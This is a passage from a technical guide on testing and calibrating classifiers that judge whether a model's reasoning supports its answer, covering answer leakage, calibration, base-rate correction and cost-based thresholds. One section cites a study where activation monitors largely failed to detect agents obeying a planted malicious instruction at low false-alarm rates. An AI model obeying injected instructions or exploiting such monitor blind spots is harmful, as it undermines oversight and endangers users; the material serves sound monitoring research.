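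Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, took a nearly opposite position. They argued that a consistency measure should give its highest score when the explanation is just the answer, since nothing could be more consistent with the answer than itself. They also acknowledged that such an explanation contains very little information about how the model reached the answer. Whether a classifier should pass such an explanation therefore depends on its labels. The classifier should fail it if the labels count missing support as a mismatch, as Santano's do.

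In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested how strongly announcing the answer affects these measures. For true-or-false questions, they scored a set of relevant facts, the same facts followed by "The answer is True", and that sentence alone. They compared their method with an uncorrected version of it and with the measure from *REV* (2022), which tries to discount restatements of the answer. Scores are comparable only within a column.

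| Explanation | Uncorrected | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts and announcement | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Announcement alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

With the uncorrected measure, adding facts to an explanation that already announced the answer did not raise the score. RORA uses a small model to find the words that reveal the answer, generates versions of the explanation with those words changed to suit each possible answer, and trains the evaluator to ignore the differences between versions.

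More recent work mostly deals with leakage in simpler ways. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used a separate language model to delete explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning before giving it to other models. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) asked the observer to predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question, so knowing the original answer was not enough. They also ran a baseline in which the observer received the original answer without the reasoning.

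Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, likewise used a second question about the same passage. Chains of thought improved the observer's exact-match accuracy by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written after the answer. But Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of other models' answers, by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for its own. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers. Using a second question avoids leakage, but it tests whether reasoning predicts behaviour on other questions, which is closer to faithfulness than to consistency.

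Deleting the last sentence of the reasoning often doesn't remove a leaked answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning and made them answer immediately. On competition maths problems, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct answers came only once the reasoning had stated the correct answer. In one example, the reasoning stated the answer 70% of the way through, so deleting the last 30% would not have removed it.

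The answer can appear much earlier than that. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), 36% to 49% of solutions to MATH-500 problems, depending on how the model was trained, contained the correct answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. Some of these may be coincidences, since an answer that is a small number can appear early for other reasons.

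Cheng and colleagues found that, on general-knowledge questions, 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the reasoning had stated the answer. The weaker models could probably already answer many of the questions without the reasoning. A classifier built on a language model could likewise score an answer by whether it seems right, with little use of the reasoning.

### A test procedure

A developer can check for these problems in five steps. The first two concern the data, and the other three change the responses themselves.

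| Step | Expected result if the classifier uses the reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep all versions of a question in the same data split | AUROC is about the same as with a random split |
| 2. Train one baseline on the answer alone and another on length alone | Both have an AUROC near 0.5, and the classifier is far above them |
| 3. Swap the answer for another option | A consistent response now gets a low score |
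| 4. Swap in reasoning from another question | The score is low, even if that reasoning ends on the same option letter |
| 5. Delete the closing sentence and any other announcement of the answer | The score falls only slightly if the remaining reasoning still supports the answer |

**Data splits.** Careful splitting matters even more with edited copies. If the training set contains the question about the train with answer B and the test set contains a copy with answer C, the classifier can flag C because C differs from the answer it saw in training.

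Answer length can be a surprisingly good baseline for detecting false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested detectors on three question-answering datasets. The length of a single answer gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. A method that compares the meanings of ten attempts reached 0.77 and 0.73. Eigenscore, which uses the model's internal representations, did no better than length for Mistral, and its scores correlated with length at 0.89.

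Length can have an even larger effect. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which covers false statements in AI descriptions of chest X-rays, a classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, question type and case category raised the AUROC to only 0.858.

A strong length baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but the classifier may not be using it. To check, the developer can measure AUROC separately for short, medium and long responses. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this with four groups of equal size and reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 across them, so length can't explain most of its detector's performance. In the longest tenth of responses the AUROC was 0.865, but that group had only 31 examples.

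The answer-only baseline detects similar problems, such as replacement answers that are all short or nearly all C. (For classifiers trained on hint experiments, the model's uncertainty about its answer is another baseline worth testing.)

Answer-swap tests need a control, because the classifier might give a low score to anything that looks edited. The developer should also take inconsistent responses and swap in the answer that their reasoning supports, which should raise their scores. If the classifier is an activation probe, the answering model has to process the edited text again before the probe can score it.

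In a reasoning swap, the replacement should come from a similar question. ReScorer's results on product explanations suggest that a mismatch in subject matter is much easier to detect than a mismatch in the argument.

Swapping part of the input can also reveal effects that deleting it doesn't. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models, which score solutions by how likely they are to be correct. Removing the question changed the scores relatively little. When reward models chose the best of 16 solutions, removing the question lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 66.1%. Pairing each solution with the wrong question changed the scores more, so the reward models did use the question when it conflicted with the solution. A consistency classifier may not need the question much either, but its score should change strongly when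 the reasoning is deleted or swapped.

When deleting the sentence that announces the answer, the developer has to leave enough reasoning for a reader to identify the answer it supports. In the train example, the developer can delete "the right option is B" but should keep the calculation that reaches 15:45. If a person can no longer tell which option the reasoning supports, a lower score is correct and the example can't be used for this test.

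### A classifier that depends on the closing sentence

Suppose a developer has 200 consistent multiple-choice responses, each ending with a sentence that names the chosen option. The pass threshold is 0.85, and missing support counts as a mismatch in the labels. The answer-only and length-only baselines have AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.54, so the data has no obvious shortcut. The table shows invented results for five versions of the responses.

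| Version | Should it pass? | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 188 of 200 |
| Answer swapped for another option | No | 8 of 200 |
| Reasoning from another question, with a closing sentence that names the same option | No | 179 of 200 |
| Closing sentence deleted | Yes | 46 of 200 |
| Only the closing sentence kept | No | 185 of 200 |

The classifier compares only the closing sentence of the reasoning with the answer. It passes almost 90% of the responses whose reasoning is about a different question, and it rejects most of the good reasoning once the closing sentence is removed. A developer who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that the classifier works, because its false alarm rate there is 6% and its miss rate is 4%.

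The classifier passes the swapped reasoning, which ends normally but contains an irrelevant argument, and it passes the closing sentence with no argument at all. The deletion result alone could not rule out that the classifier was reacting to text that stops abruptly, but these results make that explanation unlikely.

This classifier would still catch the original train answer, where the closing sentence of the reasoning gives B and the model answers C. A few lines of code that compare the two letters would also catch it, using less compute. Neither would catch a model that calculates an arrival time of 15:45, writes that the right option is C and then answers C.

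The developer could add examples with swapped reasoning and deleted closing sentences to the training data. The retrained classifier may have learned to handle only those edits, so the developer would need to test it on edits it hasn't seen, such as moving a misleading announcement to the start of the reasoning.

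## Turning raw scores into probabilities

A classifier can rank answers well even when its scores are far from the actual probabilities that the answers are consistent, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance. Suppose one classifier is perfectly calibrated and a second returns the square root of the first one's score. Both have the same AUROC because taking square roots keeps the order. But an answer that gets 0.73 from the first gets 0.854 from the second, so the second would pass it at a threshold of 0.85, even though only 73% of answers with that first score are consistent.

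Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC therefore can't show whether a score can be used as a probability.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of estimating the chance that an LLM judge has picked the better of two responses, asking the judge for its confidence and using an activation probe. For one judge, both methods had an AUROC of 0.69, but the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the estimated chance and the actual accuracy, was 0.113 for the stated confidence and 0.048 for the probe.

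Better ranking can come with worse calibration. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which covers shortcuts in physics questions, adding other features to an activation probe raised its AUROC from 0.760 to 0.772 but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.104 to 0.171.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

To calibrate a classifier, a developer fits a second, much smaller model that converts raw scores into probabilities. This requires labelled answers that the classifier didn't train on. Classifiers separate their own training examples better than new ones, so fitting on those training examples would push the probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

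Platt scaling, also called logistic scaling, passes the raw score f through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(Af + B))

where p is the probability that the answer is consistent. The developer chooses A and B to minimise the same loss as for a logistic-regression probe, without the penalty on large weights.

If the classifier already returns scores from 0 to 1, f can be the log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). If the fit gives A = −0.5 and B = 0, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.05 becomes 0.19, which would suit an overconfident classifier. Fixing B at 0 gives a one-parameter version called temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found it surprisingly effective.

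Platt's method replaces the labels y = 1 and y = 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for the N₊ positive examples and 1/(N₋ + 2) for the N₋ negative ones (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*). With 190 consistent answers and 10 inconsistent ones, the targets are 0.995 and 0.083. These softer targets keep the curve from becoming too extreme when there are few examples.

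Isotonic regression doesn't assume an S-shape. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest total squared error, using these steps:

1. Sort the answers by raw score and give each a value of 1 if it is consistent and 0 if not.
2. Wherever a value is at least as high as the next one, merge the two and replace both with their average, weighted by the number of answers in each.
3. Repeat until the values only rise.

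Here is the result for eight invented answers:

| Raw score | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Isotonic regression gives the top two answers a probability of 1 based on two examples, which is clearly too confident. It also gives many answers the same probability, so a threshold has to pass or reject each group of tied answers together.

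Platt scaling usually needs fewer labels than isotonic regression. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested both methods on eight problems with 32 to 8,192 calibration examples. Calibration helped their classifiers even with very small sets, and Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression below about 2,000 examples. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, advises against using isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 examples.

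Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used only about 100 examples to calibrate probes that predicted whether medical answers were correct. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341 for the raw scores, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression.

*Low-Shot Validation* (2021) reports one exception, in which isotonic regression did better with only tens of labels on data where one class was very rare. Mismatches are often rare too, so a developer could reasonably compare both methods on separate data. The number of mismatches matters more than the total number of examples. At a base rate of 5%, 1,000 labelled answers include only about 50 mismatches, and if the classifier works well, few of those will have high scores.

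### Checking the probabilities

A reliability table groups test answers by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its answers that were consistent with the stated reasoning. This one shows invented results for 1,000 answers.

| Score | Answers | Average score | Share consistent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 200 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
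| 0.50 to 0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 200 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row:

ECE = 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.026

The answers in the last row are the ones that pass at a threshold of 0.85. Their scores imply 6 inconsistent answers out of 100, but there are 24. Wilson's formula gives a range of 67% to 83% for the true share of consistent answers in that row, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier's ECE is still below 0.05, which Mishra and colleagues note is generally considered well calibrated, because the other 900 answers have accurate scores. It therefore helps to put row boundaries at the planned thresholds and to read the top row separately.

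*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) reports a large gap between confidence and accuracy in Jev, a commercial decision model that its vendor describes as calibrated. On a hate-speech dataset, Jev gave 45.5% of the examples a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 67.4% of those classifications were correct. Its overall expected calibration error (ECE) on that dataset was 0.279, so the average also revealed the problem. On a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, its ECE was at most 0.020.

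ECE also depends on how the developer chooses the rows, and small test sets inflate it. With 100 test answers spread evenly over ten rows, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. Mishra and colleagues tested on only about 100 examples, so some of the error they measured after Platt scaling may be noise.

The Brier score needs no rows. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

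Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

In the Brier score, a consistent answer given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and an inconsistent one adds 0.81. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also measures how well a classifier separates consistent answers from inconsistent ones. If 5% of answers are inconsistent, a classifier that gives every answer 0.95 has an ECE of zero, although it can't tell any two answers apart. Its Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, so a useful classifier has to score lower than that at this base rate.

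Calibration can make nearly useless scores look good. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), four calibration methods brought expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero for almost every score, including the least informative, on a random split of the data. AUROC still showed which scores were useful, so a developer should report AUROC alongside the Brier score and the reliability table.

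### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often train on equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent answers, because a random sample would contain too few mismatches to learn from. The resulting probabilities reflect that 50% base rate and will overstate the chance of a mismatch if mismatches are less common when the classifier is used.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to see with the probability of inconsistency, which is 1 minus the consistency score. In odds form, the rule is

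odds of inconsistency for this answer = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a given score is among inconsistent answers than among consistent ones. Suppose the classifier gives an answer a 0.8 probability of inconsistency, and half the answers in its training data were inconsistent. The odds for this answer are 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the odds in the training data were 0.5/0.5, or 1. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

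If only 5% of answers in use are inconsistent, the odds from the base rate are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Multiplying by 4 gives 4/19, and converting back to a probability gives 4/23, or about 0.17. The consistency score therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.83. For a probability of inconsistency q, a training base rate b and a new base rate b′, the general formula is

q′ = q(b′/b) / [q(b′/b) + (1 − q)(1 − b′)/(1 − b)]

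The correction shifts every answer's log-odds by the same amount, so it changes which answers clear a fixed threshold but not their ranking.

The new base rate has to be roughly right. In the same example, the corrected probability would be 0.08 at a base rate of 2% and 0.31 at 10%. The original probabilities also have to be calibrated for the training mix, since the formula would not remove any overconfidence in them. If the developer fitted the calibration curve on a random sample of answers from actual use, the curve already reflects the right base rate, and applying the formula would correct for it twice.

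*ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a tool for predicting antibiotic resistance. Hospitals can enter their local resistance rate, and the software adjusts each prediction to match. The adjustment relies on the assumption that resistant cases look the same at every hospital, that non-resistant cases do too, and that only their proportions differ.

For a consistency classifier, the assumption is that consistent and inconsistent answers in use each look like their counterparts in the training data. Training on edited transcripts could easily violate this assumption. If the edits are blunt contradictions and real mismatches are subtle, the classifier will tend to give a real mismatch too low a likelihood ratio, even when the exact base rate is known.

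Afrin and Shihab tested this kind of correction on LLM judges' estimates of whether answers were correct. When they changed only the share of correct answers, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 using an estimated share and to 0.173 using the true one. When they moved calibration curves between real tasks, such as maths and summarisation, the corrected scores had a worse Brier score than the raw scores in 49% of cases, compared with 34% for Platt scaling alone. They conclude that the tasks differed in more than their base rates. That seems right, but estimating each new base rate from 16 unlabelled answers probably also made the correction worse. Iqbal and colleagues found that a similar correction helped Jev on two of five datasets when they changed only the class shares, and that recalibrating with labels helped far more.

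### Calibrating LLM judges with probes

The December 2025 study by Radharapu and colleagues is a useful example of how to calibrate a consistency classifier. Their judge models wrote their reasoning and then compared two responses. A linear probe used the judge's activations at the last token, usually from a middle layer, to estimate the probability that the verdict was correct. The researchers trained each probe on 4,000 labelled verdicts, half from tasks with a correct answer and half from human preferences, with the Brier score as the loss.

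The probes were compared with three baselines. One used the judge's stated confidence. The other two ran the judge ten times; one measured how often the verdicts matched a particular verdict, and the other measured how often they matched the most common one. The table gives the ECE averaged over six judges.

| Test data | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Majority of ten runs | Probe |
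|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct answer | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Human preferences | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| JudgeBench (new dataset) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| RewardBench (new dataset) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The probes needed about a tenth of the compute of the ten-run methods. They don't have this advantage over stated confidence, which also needs only one run.

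On average, the probes were the best calibrated on every dataset except RewardBench, where they were the worst. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' conservative estimates on an easy dataset. Judges were right about 86% of the time on RewardBench, but only 58% to 79% of the time on the different parts of the training dataset. A probe that had learned the lower rates would underestimate the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, which is the same problem as a changed base rate. The training loss also affected calibration. For Llama 70B, replacing the usual logistic-regression loss with the Brier score lowered ECE from 0.218 to 0.062 on JudgeBench but raised it from 0.065 to 0.120 on RewardBench.

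Stated confidence may be a weak baseline because it makes little use of the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that small models' activations contained a good estimate of their accuracy, but the direction encoding it was almost unrelated to the direction encoding their stated confidence.

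However, the probes learned from 4,000 labels, while the baselines used none. Calibrating the baselines with labels can remove much of the difference. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), four confidence measures based on the model's output had an ECE of 0.016 to 0.037 after Platt scaling, compared with 0.039 and 0.072 for two probes, though one of the probes still had the best Brier score. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found stated confidence competitive with a linear probe on ECE after isotonic regression.

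A probe could also have low calibration error and still be poor at picking out wrong verdicts. On JudgeBench, the probe for Llama 70B had an ECE of 0.077 but an AUROC of only 0.58.

These probabilities concern whether a judge's verdict is correct, so the error figures don't show how well anyone could calibrate a consistency score. A developer could still train the same kind of probe on labels for whether the reasoning supports the answer, then test it on new datasets. But calibrating a consistency score on correctness labels would turn it into an estimate of correctness. *CoRA* (2026) measures ECE against correctness and uses a separate score for how well the reasoning supports the answer.

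## Choosing the pass and warn thresholds

In the train example, answers that scored at least 0.85 passed and answers below 0.50 failed. A calibrated score of 0.85 means a 15% chance of a mismatch, but the operator still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Most of the usual rules for setting a threshold depend on unstated assumptions about that harm.

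### Common rules

| Rule | Where the threshold goes | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.5 | At 0.5 | Scores are calibrated, and a miss costs the same as a false alarm |
| Youden's rule | Where the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by the most | A ratio of costs that depends on the base rate |
| Percentile | At, say, the 5th percentile of scores on known consistent answers | New consistent answers will score like the old ones |
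| False-alarm budget | Where the classifier catches the most mismatches without exceeding a set false alarm rate | The budget reflects what false alarms cost |
| Review capacity | Where the number of flagged answers matches what reviewers can handle | Mismatches don't become more common |

A threshold of 0.5 is often just a default. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it throughout and also tests 0.45 and 0.55. The results moved by at most 1.66 points on four maths and science benchmarks and 3.37 points on a financial one. This is reassuring about small changes, but it doesn't show how the results would change at 0.9, a threshold an operator might need.

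The same threshold can also produce different false alarm rates in different classifiers. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide whether an assistant should offer a hint. To keep false alarms at 2%, one model needed a threshold of 0.205 and another needed 0.725. At a threshold of 0.5, the first would have a false alarm rate below 1% and the second between 5% and 10%.

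Youden's rule comes from medical testing. It looks neutral because it gives the detection rate and the false alarm rate equal weight. To see what it assumes, let π be the base rate, d the share of inconsistent answers that the classifier flags and f the share of consistent answers that it flags. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the average cost per answer is

π(1 − d)M + (1 − π)fF

Minimising this is the same as maximising πMd − (1 − π)Ff. Youden's rule maximises d − f, which is equivalent only if

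M/F = (1 − π)/π

The Youden's J rule treats one miss as being as bad as 19 false alarms when the base rate is 5%, but only four when it is 20%. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that few decision makers would want this ratio to change with the base rate. A miss does the same harm to the person who reads the answer no matter how common mismatches are. Smits accepts the rule for some screening programmes, where the disease is rare and a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment.

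The percentile rule needs only consistent answers, which are easy to collect, but it doesn't measure how many mismatches the classifier misses. For a single threshold on a single classifier, a false-alarm budget gives the same result, because raising the threshold as far as the budget allows never catches fewer mismatches. The budget becomes a separate rule when there are several settings to choose from. *HALMES* (2026), which deals with false statements by models that describe images, uses one threshold to switch a correction on and a lower one to switch it off. Among the pairs of thresholds that stay within the budget, it uses the pair with the highest recall.

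In practice, review capacity often determines the threshold. If a service produces 10,000 answers a day and its reviewers can check 500, the operator can flag the lowest-scoring 5%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues similarly vary the fraction of inputs that a detector of harmful requests passes on to a second detector that uses more compute. The weakness of this approach is that the number of reviews stays fixed when mismatches increase. If the mismatch rate rises from 5% to 20%, there are 2,000 mismatches a day, and at least 1,500 of them will pass even if the classifier ranks perfectly.

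An operator can also set a target accuracy for the accepted cases. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict a model's answer before the model reasoned. They used the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the accepted predictions on validation data were right. If no threshold met the target, the system accepted none of the probe's predictions and let the model reason as usual. Passing no answers is also a sensible default for a consistency classifier that can't meet its target.

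### Comparing methods under different rules

Accuracy and F1 depend on the threshold, so a comparison can be misleading if each method's threshold is set by a different rule. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compares activation probes with other ways of detecting false answers. Its accuracy figures use a threshold of 0.5 for the probes and Youden's rule for every other method. About half of the answers are false, and on balanced data Youden's rule picks the threshold with the highest accuracy, so the other methods had tuned thresholds while the probes used a default.

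Accuracy depends on the threshold, so it can misrepresent how well a classifier ranks answers. On a set of simple facts, such as capital cities, a linear probe on Llama had an accuracy of 93.3%, and a small neural network on the same model had 98.8%. Both had an AUROC of 1.00, meaning they ranked the answers almost perfectly, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for the linear probe. On Llama's answers to one benchmark, Eigenscore had an AUROC of 0.433, which is worse than guessing, and an accuracy of 52.8%, which is slightly better than guessing. This can happen if the same answers are used both to choose the threshold and to measure accuracy.

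F1 was even less stable. One method, which checks whether several attempts at a question give identical text, had an AUROC of 0.50 on a fact-checking benchmark for both Llama and Qwen, but its F1 was 0.678 for Llama and 0.010 for Qwen. The method gave nearly every answer the same score, so any threshold put almost all of them on the same side.

None of this changes the main result, because the probes' AUROC was at least 0.367 higher than that of any method based on repeated attempts. If the gap had been smaller, the choice of threshold rules could have determined which method scored best. A fairer comparison would give every method the same false alarm rate and choose the thresholds on separate data.

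### Deriving two thresholds from costs

Suppose a warning sends the answer to a reviewer who always judges it correctly. Let p be the probability that the answer is inconsistent, which is 1 minus the calibrated consistency score. Let M be the loss from passing an inconsistent answer, W the loss from a review, and B the loss from blocking a consistent answer. Passing a consistent answer or blocking an inconsistent one incurs no loss.

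| Action | Cost if consistent | Cost if inconsistent | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | M | pM |
| Warn and review | W | W | W |
| Fail | B | 0 | (1 − p)B |

Passing has a lower expected loss than reviewing when pM < W, or p < W/M. Failing has a lower expected loss than reviewing when (1 − p)B < W, or p > 1 − W/B. With M = 100, W = 2 and B = 10, the operator should pass an answer when p is below 0.02 and fail it when p is above 0.8. Since the consistency score is 1 − p, the pass threshold is 0.98 and the warn threshold is 0.20.

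These thresholds are far from the 0.85 and 0.50 in the train example. Those would be right if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as having to do a review, and blocking a good answer were twice as bad.

The warn band vanishes when reviews are too expensive. The two limits on p meet when W/M = 1 − W/B, which gives

W = MB / (M + B)

With M = 100 and B = 10, this is about 9.1. If the loss from a review is higher than that, review never has the lowest expected loss, and the operator needs only one threshold. The operator passes an answer when pM < (1 − p)B, or p < B/(M + B), which corresponds to a consistency score above 0.91. The threshold is 0.5 when M and B are equal, so a fixed 0.5 makes sense only in that case.

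The derivation is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If every error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should choose one class when the probability of the other is below c, and reject anything in between. The probabilities don't have to be exact, as long as they fall on the correct side of each threshold. For example, with a pass threshold of 0.98, an answer with a 0.1% chance of a mismatch and one with a 1% chance both pass.

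Errors in the probabilities matter close to the thresholds. If answers scored just above 0.98 are really consistent only 94% of the time, passing one has an expected cost of 6, three times the cost of reviewing it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns similarly about scores estimated from data.

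The developer can also choose both thresholds without the formula, by minimising the total cost on labelled examples, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes. For a consistency classifier, the developer would try many pairs of thresholds and, for each pair, add up M for each miss, W for each review and B for each consistent answer that fails. If the labelled set has a higher share of mismatches than normal use, the developer has to weight the examples to match the real base rate.

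The assumption that review always settles the case is the least realistic one. Suppose that reviewers miss 30% of the inconsistent answers they see, about what Claude Opus 4.6 missed in Santano's test, but never reject a consistent one. The expected cost of a review rises from W to W + 0.3pM. Passing is then cheaper when p < W/(0.7M), or about 0.029, and failing is cheaper when

p > (B − W) / (B + 0.3M) = 8/40 = 0.2

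The pass threshold falls only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.97, but the warn threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.80 because it is no longer worth sending a doubtful answer to a reviewer who may let it through. An operator who plans to use an LLM judge for the second check should therefore measure the judge's miss rate before setting the warn threshold. A warning that only adds a caution most readers ignore is closer to a pass than to a review.

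*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* includes a simpler way to set a band. The developer picks one threshold and sends the large model every case whose score is within a fixed log-odds distance of it. With the costs above and perfect reviewers, the single threshold is 0.91, and the best band runs from 0.20 to 0.98. The lower edge is more than twice as far from 0.91 in log-odds as the upper edge, so a symmetric band would be a poor fit.

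### A worked example with 10,000 answers

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers, 5% of them inconsistent. At the operator's thresholds, 85% of consistent answers get a pass, 12% a warn and 3% a fail. For inconsistent answers, the figures are 20%, 40% and 40%.

| | Pass | Warn | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 8,075 | 1,140 | 285 | 9,500 |
| Inconsistent | 100 | 200 | 200 | 500 |
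| Total | 8,175 | 1,340 | 485 | 10,000 |
| Share inconsistent | 1.2% | 14.9% | 41.2% | 5.0% |

Of the 8,175 answers that pass, 1.2% are inconsistent, compared with a base rate of 5%. These still make up a fifth of all inconsistent answers, and they reached users. The fail column is worse, since 285 of the 485 blocked answers were consistent.

If the base rate rises to 20% and the splits stay the same, 7,200 answers pass and 400 of them (5.6%) are inconsistent. A pass is now more than four times as likely to be wrong, even though the classifier and thresholds haven't changed. The next table compares the costs of several policies, using M = 100, W = 2 and B = 10 and assuming perfect reviewers.

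| Policy | Cost at a 5% base rate | Cost at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, warn and fail as above | 15,530 | 45,920 |
| Review every answer that doesn't pass | 13,650 | 45,600 |
| Review every answer | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pass every answer | 50,000 | 200,000 |

At a 5% base rate, the classifier saves money compared with reviewing everything. But the operator would save more by reviewing the answers that fail, because failing an answer is worthwhile only when the probability that it is inconsistent is above 0.8, and 41% of these answers are inconsistent. At a 20% base rate, the classifier costs more than twice as much as reviewing everything, and almost all of that cost comes from the 400 inconsistent answers it misses.

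The cost formula still gives thresholds of 0.98 and 0.20 at the new base rate, but the developer has to correct the scores for the higher rate. Fewer answers will then reach 0.98, and more will go to review.

A high base rate can also make a weak classifier look good. The detector of wrong answers in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) had an AUROC of only 0.69, yet 85.2% of the answers it flagged at one threshold were wrong. Three in four of all the answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would have been right 75% of the time.

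### Very low false alarm rates

A false alarm rate of 15%, as in the example above, is too high for many services. AUROC is a poor guide to how a classifier will do at a false alarm rate of 1% or 5%, because it averages over every possible threshold. Suppose that 6% of consistent answers score below every inconsistent answer and the other 94% score above every one. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags no more than 5% of the consistent answers catches none of the inconsistent answers.

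A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a classifier will detect many cases at a low false alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe that read an AI agent's activations after the agent had seen a planted malicious instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. On two other tasks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 but detected only 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% threshold. To focus on low false alarm rates, Cunningham and colleagues measure the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale, for false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

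Part of the difficulty in Gao's first test was that false alarms add up. Gao counted them per group of ten attempts at the same task, and one bad score counted against the whole group. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who scores every answer in a long agent task should therefore set the limit on false alarms per task.

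Large models that reason before classifying have a particular problem at low false alarm rates. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) had models detect unsafe text and answers not supported by a source document. The models either wrote out their reasoning before choosing a label or chose one straight away. The score was the probability the model gave to the label "unsafe" or "fail". The table gives average results in percent for the three models trained for these tasks.

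| Model and task | Accuracy, with reasoning | Accuracy, without | Recall at 1% false alarms, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsafe text | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Lynx 8B, unsupported answers | 83.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| Lynx 70B, unsupported answers | 86.5 | 76.4 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

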